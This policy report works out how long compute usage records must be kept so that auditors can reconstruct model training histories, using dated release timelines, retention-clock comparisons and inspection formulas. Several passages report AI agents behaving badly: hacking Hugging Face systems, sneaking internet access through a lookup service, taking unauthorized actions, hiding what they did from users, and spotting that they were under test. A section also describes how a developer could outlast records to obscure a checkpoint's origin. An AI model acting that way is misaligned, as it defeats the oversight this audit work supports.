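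Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier, which would be between late January and late April 2024. But Anthropic released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and Amodei didn't specify which one he meant or whether "training" included post-training.

The remark implies a wait of about two to five months for the June version and six to nine months for the October version. If Anthropic made both versions from the same base model, the longer wait mostly reflects reuse of that model, as with DeepSeek-V3.2, rather than a delay in releasing a finished model.

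### GPT-5.5 and the model code-named Spud

OpenAI reportedly finished pretraining Spud around 24 March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 23 April and to outside software developers a day later. If Spud became GPT-5.5, the whole wait, including post-training, was about 30 days.

The evidence that Spud and GPT-5.5 are the same model is fairly good but not conclusive. A blog post, *The OpenAI Trajectory*, says outright that they are, but it is a weak source. The order of releases also fits, because *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 was already on sale when Spud's pretraining reportedly ended. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as "a new class of intelligence" and designed it together with the Nvidia systems that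 trained it, which suggests a new base model.

The testing dates are harder to explain. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, began work on two early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 on 2 April, nine days after the reported end of pretraining. OpenAI would have had to turn a new base model into something worth testing in that time. This is possible, since DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 8.3 days, and outside testers often get unfinished versions. But pretraining could also have ended some time before the report, which would make the wait longer than 30 days, or Spud could have been a different model from GPT-5.5.

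### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an unusually exact date for first internal deployment, 24 February 2026, when staff could start using an early version. Before that, for the first time, the company had set aside 24 hours to check that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems. Selected partners got access on 7 April, 42 days after the internal deployment.

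Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. The company notes that its safety policy did not require this decision.

The February version was only the first, so Anthropic probably kept changing the weights, and the hold before partner access was probably shorter than 42 days. The wait for general release was much longer. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* pointed out that the public still couldn't use Mythos Preview four months after the internal deployment.

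On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This was a new model, so its release date doesn't belong in the timeline of Mythos Preview. If the two models shared a base, though, even the last records of that base's pretraining were at least 15 weeks old when Fable 5 came out.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the date news reports generally give for the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the model only to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access "in the coming days". Under the definitions used here, partner access began on 3 September and general release came shortly afterwards.

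OpenAI's own documents give some earlier dates:

- **July:** OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's.
- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that tests "over the past few days" had shown large advances in Astra's hacking ability. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet new security rules.
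- **18 August:** A significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra, as it reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- **3 September:** The first outside organisations got access.

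OpenAI was therefore running Astra internally at least 27 days before partners got access. The first day of internal use is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a period of restricted internal deployment before more staff could use the model as a coding assistant, but gives no dates.

The system card also shows some wait between the end of training and release, because OpenAI built several of its tests after Astra had finished training. Designing and running these tests would have taken at least a few days.

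The only estimate of when pretraining ended comes from an outside source, the LifeArchitect website's page *GPT-6*. It gives a date of about July 2026, which would mean a wait of five to nine weeks until partner access. This estimate deserves little weight because the page also dates the pause in reinforcement learning to 14–28 August, while OpenAI was already describing a two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August.

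### How reliable the dates are

| Model | Event | Date | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training | By August 2022 | Medium | Outside experts began joining then, but the exact day is unknown |
| GPT-4 | General release | March 2023 | High | Public launch |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | January to April 2024 | Low | Amodei's remark does not specify the version or stage |
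| GPT-5.5 | End of pretraining | About 24 March 2026 | Low | Reported date, and the link to Spud is unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.5 | General release | 23 April 2026 | High | OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal deployment | 24 February 2026 | High | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Partner access | 7 April 2026 | High | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Fable 5 | General release | 9 June 2026 | Medium | Fits the model's withdrawal three days later |
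| GPT-6 Astra | End of pretraining | About July 2026 | Low | Outside estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | First internal deployment | By early August 2026 | Medium | OpenAI confirms use by then but not the first day |
| GPT-6 Astra | Partner access | 3 September 2026 | High | OpenAI's system card and news reports |
| GPT-6 Astra | General release | Days after 3 September 2026 | Medium | OpenAI's stated plan |

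Confidence is highest for the events that outsiders could see. The end of pretraining matters most for calculating the age of the oldest records, but for the two newest OpenAI models, the evidence for its date is the weakest in the table.

### What a knowledge cutoff can show

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Training can't have ended before this date, but it may have continued after it.

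A model can't learn about an event before it happens, so some of its training must take place after its knowledge cutoff. The wait between training and release therefore can't be longer than the time from the cutoff to release. DeepSeek-V3 has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, and DeepSeek released it in late December, so the wait was at most about five months. It was almost certainly much shorter, because pretraining probably took up a good part of that time.

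A model's data cutoff doesn't show when training ended, because a developer can collect the data in June and train on it until October. It also doesn't show when training started, as with Llama 3.1. A developer can train an old base model on recent text, which gives the model a recent cutoff even though its first pretraining records may be more than a year old.

OpenAI hasn't clearly stated Astra's knowledge cutoff in its launch documents. However, it tested the model on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that became public between June and August 2026, and it describes all of them as later than the cutoff. The cutoff was therefore in June at the latest, at least two months before partner access. This fits LifeArchitect's estimate that pretraining ended in July, but it would also fit an end in May or August.

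Auditors could use the same kind of test to check a developer's claims. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it exploited a different one from 2024 that it had in memory. If a model without internet access can give the details of a flaw that became public in May, its developer must have trained it on something written after that. If it can't, the auditor learns much less, because the training data may not have included those details.

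### What fills the wait

The wait between pretraining and release begins with post-training, which a security problem can stop altogether, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

Testing continues after training ends, and a single test can take days. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a web browser without their help, it needed 29 hours to break into a test version and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official one.

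Tests can also use a lot of computation. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Usage records would show this work, but it didn't change the model's weights. An auditor who assumed that heavy chip use meant training would think Astra's training ended later than it did.

Safeguards are harder to prepare in advance. Some of OpenAI's filters look for patterns in a model's internal activity. These patterns differ between models, so the company has to train and adjust the filters for each one. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that it delayed parts of the model's development and release over "several weeks" while it strengthened protections.

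A developer also needs enough chips to serve its customers. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that limiting the first release of Astra would give the company time to expand capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". Early customers also help find problems. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, including the Bank of New York, which told Goldman it had been testing the model in recent weeks.

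These activities run at the same time, so adding up their lengths would overstate the wait. Cutting one may not bring the release forward if another takes just as long.

### How long outside testers get

Outside testers usually have access to a model for only a small part of the wait. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements, recommends at least 20 business days (four weeks if there are no public holidays) for most evaluations of systemic risk. The table's figures for models before GPT-6 Astra come mainly from the system cards and testers' reports that miclchen quotes.

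| Model | Tester | Time for testing | First access to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days | 9 days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Three weeks | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated |
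| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 21 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | Not stated |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the EU figure. METR, a US group that evaluates AI models, confirms that it received access four weeks before release. If it kept access until release day, it had 20 business days, but its evaluation took only three weeks, or 15 business days. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, only six of them weekdays.

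Short access limits what testers can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. Apollo had three days with Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because time was limited and partly because Astra often recognised that it was in a test.

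Testers can also run out of time to check the last fixes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute could not verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked.

The list may not be representative, because it covers only tests with published lengths. A longer testing period also doesn't always mean that a finished model was waiting for release. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, but they had versions from different stages of training.

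The testers' first day is still useful for dating a model, because a working version must have existed by then. GPT-5.5 existed in some form at least 21 days before release, even if the reported date for Spud is wrong. These dates are also easier to check than a developer's account of its own training, since the testers keep their own records.

### Review by the US government

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

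The main reason is that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and was then unavailable for 19. Measuring its wait up to its return instead of its first release would add 22 days.

AI Futures Notes suggests that the controls may have delayed Anthropic's internal use of Fable as well, though not the development of new models. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

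Thirty days is long compared with some recent waits. If GPT-5.5's pretraining really ended on 24 March, the government would have needed access to the base model that same day to have it for 30 days before release. To offer a nearly finished model for the full 30 days, the developer would have had to release later.

It's difficult to know how often this happens. Access "up to" 30 days before release can mean a few days, and a government can test a model while the developer is still working on its safeguards. OpenAI planned tests of Astra with government agencies, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). No public document shows how many days the government's tests added, if any. In early November, the administration was still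 refusing to release information on the framework, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

### The case against long waits

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in AI Futures Notes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. Its main concern is that companies will use unreleased models to build the next ones. A model with dangerous goals could then pass them on to its successors before anyone outside the company has seen it. A long wait also leaves the public and governments knowing less about what AI can do, and leaves a few people in control of the most capable models. On this view, Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

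The strongest reason to delay release is the risk of misuse. A model that can break into well-protected systems could help criminals as soon as it goes on sale, and a few months' head start lets defenders fix the flaws it finds. The AI Futures Project accepts that delays probably reduce this risk in the short term, and that public release helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or train on its outputs. But it considers Mythos-level models unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it describes its recommendation as tentative.

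This disagreement affects record-keeping whichever side is right. During a long wait, a model may be doing important work inside the company, so outsiders may want to audit it well before its general release. If auditors have to wait until then, the company must keep its oldest records through the months of internal use.

### Whether the wait is getting longer

| Model | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
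| GPT-4 (2023) | End of training to general release | About seven months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version (2024) | Training to general release | Two to five months |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Reported end of pretraining to general release | 30 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | First internal deployment to partner access | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Known internal use to partner access | At least 27 days |

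The wait appears to shrink from seven months to one across the first three rows, but these rows cover only three models from two companies, and the dates for two of the models are weak. The last two rows measure something else, so they can't extend the trend.

Frequent releases don't prove that waits are short either. A company that releases a model every six weeks could still hold each one for six months if it had several waiting at once.

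Waits have also lengthened for the most capable models of 2026. Mythos Preview had spent four months in internal use without a general release. *The OpenAI Trajectory* reports that internal testing of GPT-5.6 began on 30 April, and the model was still under government restrictions when AI Futures Notes discussed it about eight weeks later, in late June. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back because of the models' hacking abilities, which were not a reason for the wait in 2023.

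The wait between training and release varies. Competition pushes companies to release an ordinary upgrade within weeks, while a model with a dangerous new ability can wait for months. When pretraining starts, nobody can know which kind a model will be, so the retention period for compute records has to be long enough for both.

Eight months from the end of pretraining to general release is a reasonable allowance. It covers GPT-4, with a little to spare, and every other general release in the table. It would fall short for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if Amodei meant that version and the training took place near the start of the range. The eight months already include post-training, so a rule-maker who uses this figure should not add the separate three-month allowance for it.

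## Choosing when the retention clock starts

A rule that requires developers to keep records for twelve months must also specify when the twelve months begin. This retention clock could start when each record is created, when the model's training ends or when the model is generally released. The delays and cancellations of 2026 show that each of these starting points fails in some cases when used alone. The safest rule requires developers to keep every record until it reaches a minimum age, and to keep records from a model's training history for longer.

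### One model, three clocks

Suppose a developer trains a model from 1 January to 30 April, holds it for seven months and makes it generally available on 1 December. If an auditor asks for the complete training history that day, the oldest record will be 11 months old.

| Clock starts at | Months it must run to reach 1 December | Expiry of the first record under a six-month period |
|---|---|---|
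| Creation of each record | 11 | 1 July |
| End of training | 7 | 1 November |
| General release | 0 | 1 June of the next year |

The retention periods in the middle column all preserve the same records, so the length of a proposed period means little unless we know when it starts. Six months from creation or from the end of training would leave the auditor with nothing, because all the training records would expire by 30 October, a month before release. Six months from release would give the auditor until June. If the auditor came a month later, every number in the middle column would rise by one.

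| Clock | Who can observe the starting event | What the developer must keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Whoever holds the record | Every record, for the same length of time | Long runs, pauses and waits can outlast it |
| End of training | Usually only the developer | All records in the model's history | The date is often unclear |
| General release | Everyone | All records in the model's history | Some models never come out |

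The creation clock is the easiest to apply. Software can delete old records without knowing what the chips were doing, and an auditor only has to check that no record younger than the limit is missing. But the timestamps have to be reliable, because a developer could backdate a record to make it expire sooner.

The other two clocks work only if the developer links each record to a model. For the end-of-training clock, the developer also has to state when training ended, and it could give too early a date by describing the last weeks of training as tests. Sending the regulator a hash of the finished weights on the day training ends would make this harder. If the released weights had a different hash, the developer would have to explain what had changed. The change could be innocent, since developers often compress a model's weights to run it more cheaply.

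### A release that never came

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal) that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

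The launch had been only days or weeks away, so OpenAI had probably finished most of the training. If the company never releases the model, a clock that runs from general release will never start. If a developer must keep records until six months after release, OpenAI would have to keep this model's records forever. But if the duty to keep records begins on the day of release, OpenAI could have deleted them all in September. An auditor would have had good reason to want them, for example to find out which part of the training had made the model more deceptive than its predecessor.

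Outsiders couldn't be sure that OpenAI had dropped the model for good. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, and Gangwar (2026) described it as cancelled in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the company had chosen not to release the model. But the Associated Press called the decision a delay in a story published by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Under a release clock, a regulator would have needed OpenAI to say whether the release was cancelled or delayed.

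The release clock would also never have started for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, or for any model a developer builds only for its own use. The creation clock would have started in all these cases, without anyone outside the company needing to know about the model.

### Delays before, during and after training

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work in 2026. The effect on the records depends on when a delay happens. This table adds six weeks to the invented timeline at different points:

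| Six-week delay | Length of training | Wait before release | Age of oldest record at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| Before training | 4 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| During training | 5.5 months | 7 months | 12.5 months |
| After training | 4 months | 8.5 months | 12.5 months |

For all training records to still exist at an audit on release day, the retention period must cover both training and the wait before release (the last column) if the clock starts when each record is created, but only the wait if it starts when training ends.

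Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The run has no records yet, so the delay doesn't add to the time its records must be kept. The delay could still mean keeping another model's records for longer. If Anthropic releases another product built on an existing base model in the meantime, it will have to keep the base model's records until someone can audit the new product.

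*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement. One commenter asked whether outsiders could distinguish the pause from a normal gap between runs, when a company has finished pretraining and moves its chips to post-training. Usage records might help, because they would show whether the company ran any pretraining-scale job in November or December. But some of those records would not belong to any model, so a retention clock based on a model's training or release would not protect them, while one that starts when each record is created would.

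OpenAI has paused training twice. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company stopped training for two weeks in late July after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August and said the pause applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. On the 25th, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, so the pause lasted between 6 and 11 days, depending on when it began. OpenAI described the new security measures on 23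 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Pretraining may have continued during the pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use. During the pause, an OpenAI researcher wrote that the company had stopped all inference, meaning it had stopped running its most capable models. Stopping inference would halt reinforcement learning, which depends on generated answers, but not pretraining.

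A model in reinforcement learning during both pauses would have lost up to 25 days. With a 25-day delay, the oldest record in the invented timeline would have been almost 12 months old at release. An 11-month clock starting when each record was created would have let the developer delete the records from the first 25 days, about a fifth of the training, before release. A seven-month clock starting at the end of training would have preserved all the records until release, because the delay would also have moved its start 25 days later.

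The chips may still have been in use during the September pause. Reuters reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and OpenAI says these tests use a lot of computation. An auditor would therefore need to know what the chips were doing, as well as how busy they were, to confirm that training had stopped.

Postponing a later stage of training lets the records of earlier stages get older, just as a pause does. On 18 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Even if that run hadn't started, it would have needed a pretrained model, and the records of that pretraining were getting older.

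A company may also pause only part of its training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in July. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the pause applied to higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. By 1 September, Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning, but not in all of these environments. If a model kept training in other environments, its records would have no gap.

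A finished model's records get older while it waits for release, even though the delay adds nothing to its history. GPT-6.1 Astra would be an example if OpenAI eventually released it unchanged. When a delay has no fixed end, nobody can calculate in advance how much longer a retention period would have to be if it started when the records were created or when training ended.

### Checkpoints that outlast their records

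A developer can get around a fixed retention period by waiting. Suppose the developer in the invented example stores its last checkpoint at the end of April. Under a 12-month creation clock, the last training records expire at the end of the following April. That May, the developer fine-tunes the stored checkpoint for a week and releases the result. The auditor finds records of that week's training but none showing where the checkpoint came from.

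A seven-month clock from the end of training would fail even sooner. The developer could delete all the records on 1 December and start fine-tuning the next day.

This needn't be deliberate. A company that cancels a model, as OpenAI did, might return to its weights a year later because it has found a way to fix the problems.

The main deterrent is that models lose value quickly. At Epoch AI's rates of progress for algorithms and hardware, the cost of training an equally good model halves every six months, so a developer that stored a model for a year would have paid about four times what an equal one would then cost. The loss may now be larger, since METR estimates, according to ABC News, that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

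A longer retention period therefore makes this trick more expensive, but still possible. A developer could use the model internally in the meantime, and one hiding a treaty breach might accept the loss.

Requiring developers to keep a run's records for as long as they keep its weights would close the gap in principle. But a regulator can't verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a checkpoint, so the rule also needs a consequence when an old checkpoint reappears. If a developer released a model that started from a checkpoint with no records or archive, the regulator could presume that its training had exceeded the compute threshold unless the developer proved otherwise.

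However, this presumption would also affect honest developers who build on another company's open model and have no access to that company's records. They would need the original developer to give the regulator an archive.

### Training without a clear end

OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of GPT-6 Astra on 28 August, six days before the first outside organisations got access to Astra. The version they received had finished training, but the Astra series as a whole had not.

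If "end of training" means the end of training for the whole series of model versions, the retention clock may not start for years. If it means the end of training for the first version only, the retention period for the pretraining records may end while the developer is still building updates on the same base model.

The middle definition of a training history works better. Under it, each version's training ends when its weights last change. Each new version restarts the retention clock for all the records it inherits, including pretraining records.

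This works only if the developer finishes the next version before the previous clock runs out. The timing would have been close for DeepSeek. The company released R1 on 20 January 2025, so a seven-month clock from the end of R1's training would have protected the records of V3's pretraining until 20 August at the latest. DeepSeek released V3.1 that same month. If it had finished training V3.1 a few weeks later, it could already have deleted the records of V3's pretraining.

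If every update restarts the retention clock, a developer that updates its model every month could never delete the original records. It would need permission to replace them with an archive.

### A minimum age and a later date

A combined rule would require a developer to keep every record for a minimum time after its creation. For records in a model's training history, the developer would also have to wait for the later of two dates, one counted from the end of training and one from general release:

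earliest deletion = latest of (creation + A, end of training + B, general release + C)

This table shows the rule for training that began on 1 January and ended on 30 April. For illustration, A is 12 months, B is nine months and C is three months. All the dates in the table are in the following year.

| Case | Creation + 12 months | End of training + 9 months | Release + 3 months | First records may be deleted |
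|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release after seven months | 1 January | 1 February | 1 March | 1 March |
| Cancelled model | 1 January | 1 February | None | 1 February |
| Failed experiment outside any model's history | 1 January | None | None | 1 January |
| Release after 12 months | 1 January | 1 February | 1 August | 1 August, if the developer knows on 1 February that a release is coming |

The formula has a gap in the last case. On 1 February, the developer may not have decided whether to release the model. If it treats the model as cancelled and deletes the records, they will be gone three months before the release. The rule therefore also needs to require a developer that still has the weights of an unreleased model to give the regulator an archive before deleting the records. After the deletion, an auditor could check only what the archive covers.

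Investigators may also need old records after an incident. Reuters reported in late October that OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack in July and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Once a developer discovers a serious incident, a rule could bar it from deleting any relevant records until the investigation ends.

The simplest records would take up very little space. If each of 10,000 chips produced one 100-byte entry an hour, a year of records would total about 9 gigabytes, roughly 1% of the size of one copy of the largest K2-Horizon model's weights. Checkpoints and training data would take up far more. To save space, a rule could apply the minimum age only to the short entries and require developers to keep the larger files only for models they have released or might still release.

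The combined rule has other drawbacks. Developers would have to label their jobs and tell the regulator when training ended, which could reveal their plans for unreleased products. They also couldn't know in advance when they could delete a record. If a developer labelled a job wrongly, only the minimum age would protect that job's records, so the minimum should be long enough to cover a plausible training history by itself.

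A rule-maker who wants a single clock should therefore start it when each record is created. This option requires the longest retention period of the three, but it also covers cancelled models and jobs with missing or false labels.

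## Calculating the shortest sufficient retention period

When developers delete usage records by age, the retention period must be at least as long as the time from the first relevant record to the day an auditor secures the records. Under the middle definition, the first relevant record normally dates from the start of the base model's pretraining. The time since then has five parts:

retention period ≥ P + W + Q + H + A − overlaps

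| Symbol | Interval | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Pretraining | First training step | Last step of pretraining |
| W | Wait, including reuse of an older base model | End of pretraining | Start of the final version's post-training |
| Q | Post-training | Start of the final version's post-training | Last change to the weights |
| H | Hold before release | Last change to the weights | General release |
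| A | Audit delay | General release | Day the auditor secures the records |

All five are wall-clock times, so they include pauses and gaps between stages. W can include some training, such as the continued pretraining DeepSeek did on an existing base model before V3.2's last round of post-training.

An auditor has secured the records once someone has copied them or the developer has stopped deleting them. A request alone doesn't secure them, because the deletion software keeps running while lawyers discuss it. If the developer takes three weeks to respond, A includes those three weeks. A rule could remove this delay from A by requiring developers to stop all deletion on the day a request arrives.

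Most overlaps arise because a published figure covers more than one stage. For example, GPT-4's seven-month wait already included some post-training, so it needs no separate Q. Stages can also overlap in practice. A developer might start post-training specialist copies a month before pretraining ends and merge them into the final model later. That month would count towards both P and Q, so the formula subtracts it once.

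The formula is for a rule-maker who has to set the retention period before anyone knows the dates. An auditor who knows the dates can count the months between them instead.

### Four worked cases

The figures in this table are in months. The last three columns show the retention period needed if the auditor secures the records on release day, three months later, or six months later.

| Case | P | W | Q | H | A = 0 | A = 3 | A = 6 |
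|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick release | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4-like wait | 3 | 0 | 7 with H | 7 with Q | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| DeepSeek chain | 2 | 11 with Q and H | 11 with W and H | 11 with W and Q | At least 13 | At least 16 | At least 19 |
| Severe case | 9 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 31 | 34 | 37 |

In the quick-release case, a new base model goes on sale a month after pretraining ends. GPT-5.5 would fit this case if it came from Spud and Spud's pretraining took three months.

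The second case combines the 95 days that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4's training run with the seven months before its release.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, public dates don't show how much of the 11 months after pretraining went to reuse, post-training and hold. If V3's pretraining began in August 2024 rather than on the latest possible date, the three totals would be 16, 19 and 22 months.

The severe case is an invented stress test. Pretraining takes nine months, Epoch AI's approximate ceiling, and the base model then waits a year before its final post-training. The seven-month hold comes after post-training, unlike in the GPT-4 case. No publicly documented model seems to have combined such long intervals, but each is plausible on its own.

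An audit delay of three to six months is not especially long. OpenAI's own review after the July attack on Hugging Face was still going on three months later, even though the company had full access to its records.

### Which periods are long enough

The next table shows how many months an auditor would have after release under each retention period. "Short by" means the first records would already be gone on release day.

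| Retention period | Quick release | GPT-4-like wait | DeepSeek chain | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Short by 1 | Short by 7 | Short by 10 | Short by 28 |
| Six months | 2 left | Short by 4 | Short by 7 | Short by 25 |
| One year | 8 left | 2 left | Short by 1 | Short by 19 |
| Two years | 20 left | 14 left | 11 left | Short by 7 |
| Three years | 32 left | 26 left | 23 left | 5 left |

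A 90-day period covers none of the cases, even if the auditor arrives on release day. Six months covers only the quick release, and only if the auditor arrives within two months of release. One year also covers only the quick release if the audit delay is three months. Two years covers the first three cases with a delay of six months, and still does if DeepSeek began pretraining V3 in August 2024. Three years covers the severe case with a delay of three months but is one month too short with a delay of six.

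The inputs are rounded to whole months, so a one-month margin could easily be estimation error. A rule-maker should treat such a case as not covered.

A retention period that is slightly too short can do a lot of damage because the developer deletes the pretraining records first. With a one-year period for the GPT-4-like model, an auditor who secures the records three months after release will find that those from the first of the three months of pretraining are gone. If the auditor takes six months, all of the pretraining records are gone. Only the records from post-training remain, and post-training probably used much less computation.

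### Why medians fall short and maxima overshoot

A rule-maker might take the median of each interval across many models and add up the medians. The result would be too short for most models. Here are five invented models, with times in months and no audit delay:

| Model | P | W | Q | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
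| D | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The medians are 3, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to five months. A five-month retention period would cover only model A. Each of the other four models has at least one unusually long interval, but the medians don't reflect this because the long interval is a different one for each model. Reuse of an old base adds nothing to the total because four of the five models have none.

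Adding up the longest value for each interval gives 6 + 9 + 3 + 6 = 24 months, but the longest training history is 13 months because no model had the longest value for every interval. Model C, for example, had a nine-month gap before its final post-training but the shortest pretraining of the five models.

The better method is to add up the intervals for each model first and then decide how many of the totals to cover. In this example, 10 months covers four of the five models and 13 months covers all five. For real models, the method requires dates for every stage, which developers rarely publish.

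Adding up the maximum length of each interval makes sense if the developer may be stretching the intervals on purpose, because the long intervals would then occur together, as in the severe case. A treaty inspector therefore has more reason to plan for the severe case than a regulator who mainly deals with ordinary commercial releases.

### Which input matters most

Adding a month to any input adds a month to the required retention period, so the inputs with the widest ranges matter most. This table starts from an ordinary model with P = 3, W = 0, Q = 1, H = 1 and A = 3, which requires eight months of retention, and changes one input at a time.

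| Input | Range tried, in months | Resulting period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, wait or reuse | 0 to 12 | 8 to 20 | 12 |
| P, pretraining | 1 to 9 | 6 to 14 | 8 |
| H, hold | 0 to 7 | 7 to 14 | 7 |
| A, audit delay | 0 to 6 | 5 to 11 | 6 |
| Q, post-training | 0.5 to 3 | 7.5 to 10 | 2.5 |

Reusing an old base model has the largest effect, which can exceed 12 months. If GPT-5 used GPT-4o's base, which OpenAI has not confirmed, its oldest training record was almost 18 months old at release.

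Longer pretraining, as forecast, would have a relatively small effect on the retention period. An increase from three months to nine would add only six months, and a developer can add more than that by building one more product on last year's base model.

Post-training has the smallest effect, even though its share of the computation is growing quickly. A better estimate of Q would barely change the retention period.

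### How Shavit's inspectors would find a hidden run

Regulators have more control over the audit delay than over the other inputs, because it depends on when and how they inspect. In an inspection scheme that Shavit worked out in detail, the developer would regularly report the hashes that its chips save at random moments, together with hashes of the matching training transcripts.

A developer with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its firmware, but most such attacks leave damage that an inspector can find. Inspectors would therefore pick chips at random and examine them in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the developer still owns it, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

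One chip with a hash from a forbidden run is enough to expose the whole run. In slightly different notation from Shavit's, the number of chips to examine at each inspection is:

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × m)))] × (m ÷ T)

- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- q is the share of the developer's chips that worked on it.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
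- m is the number of days between inspections.
- T is the length of the run in days.

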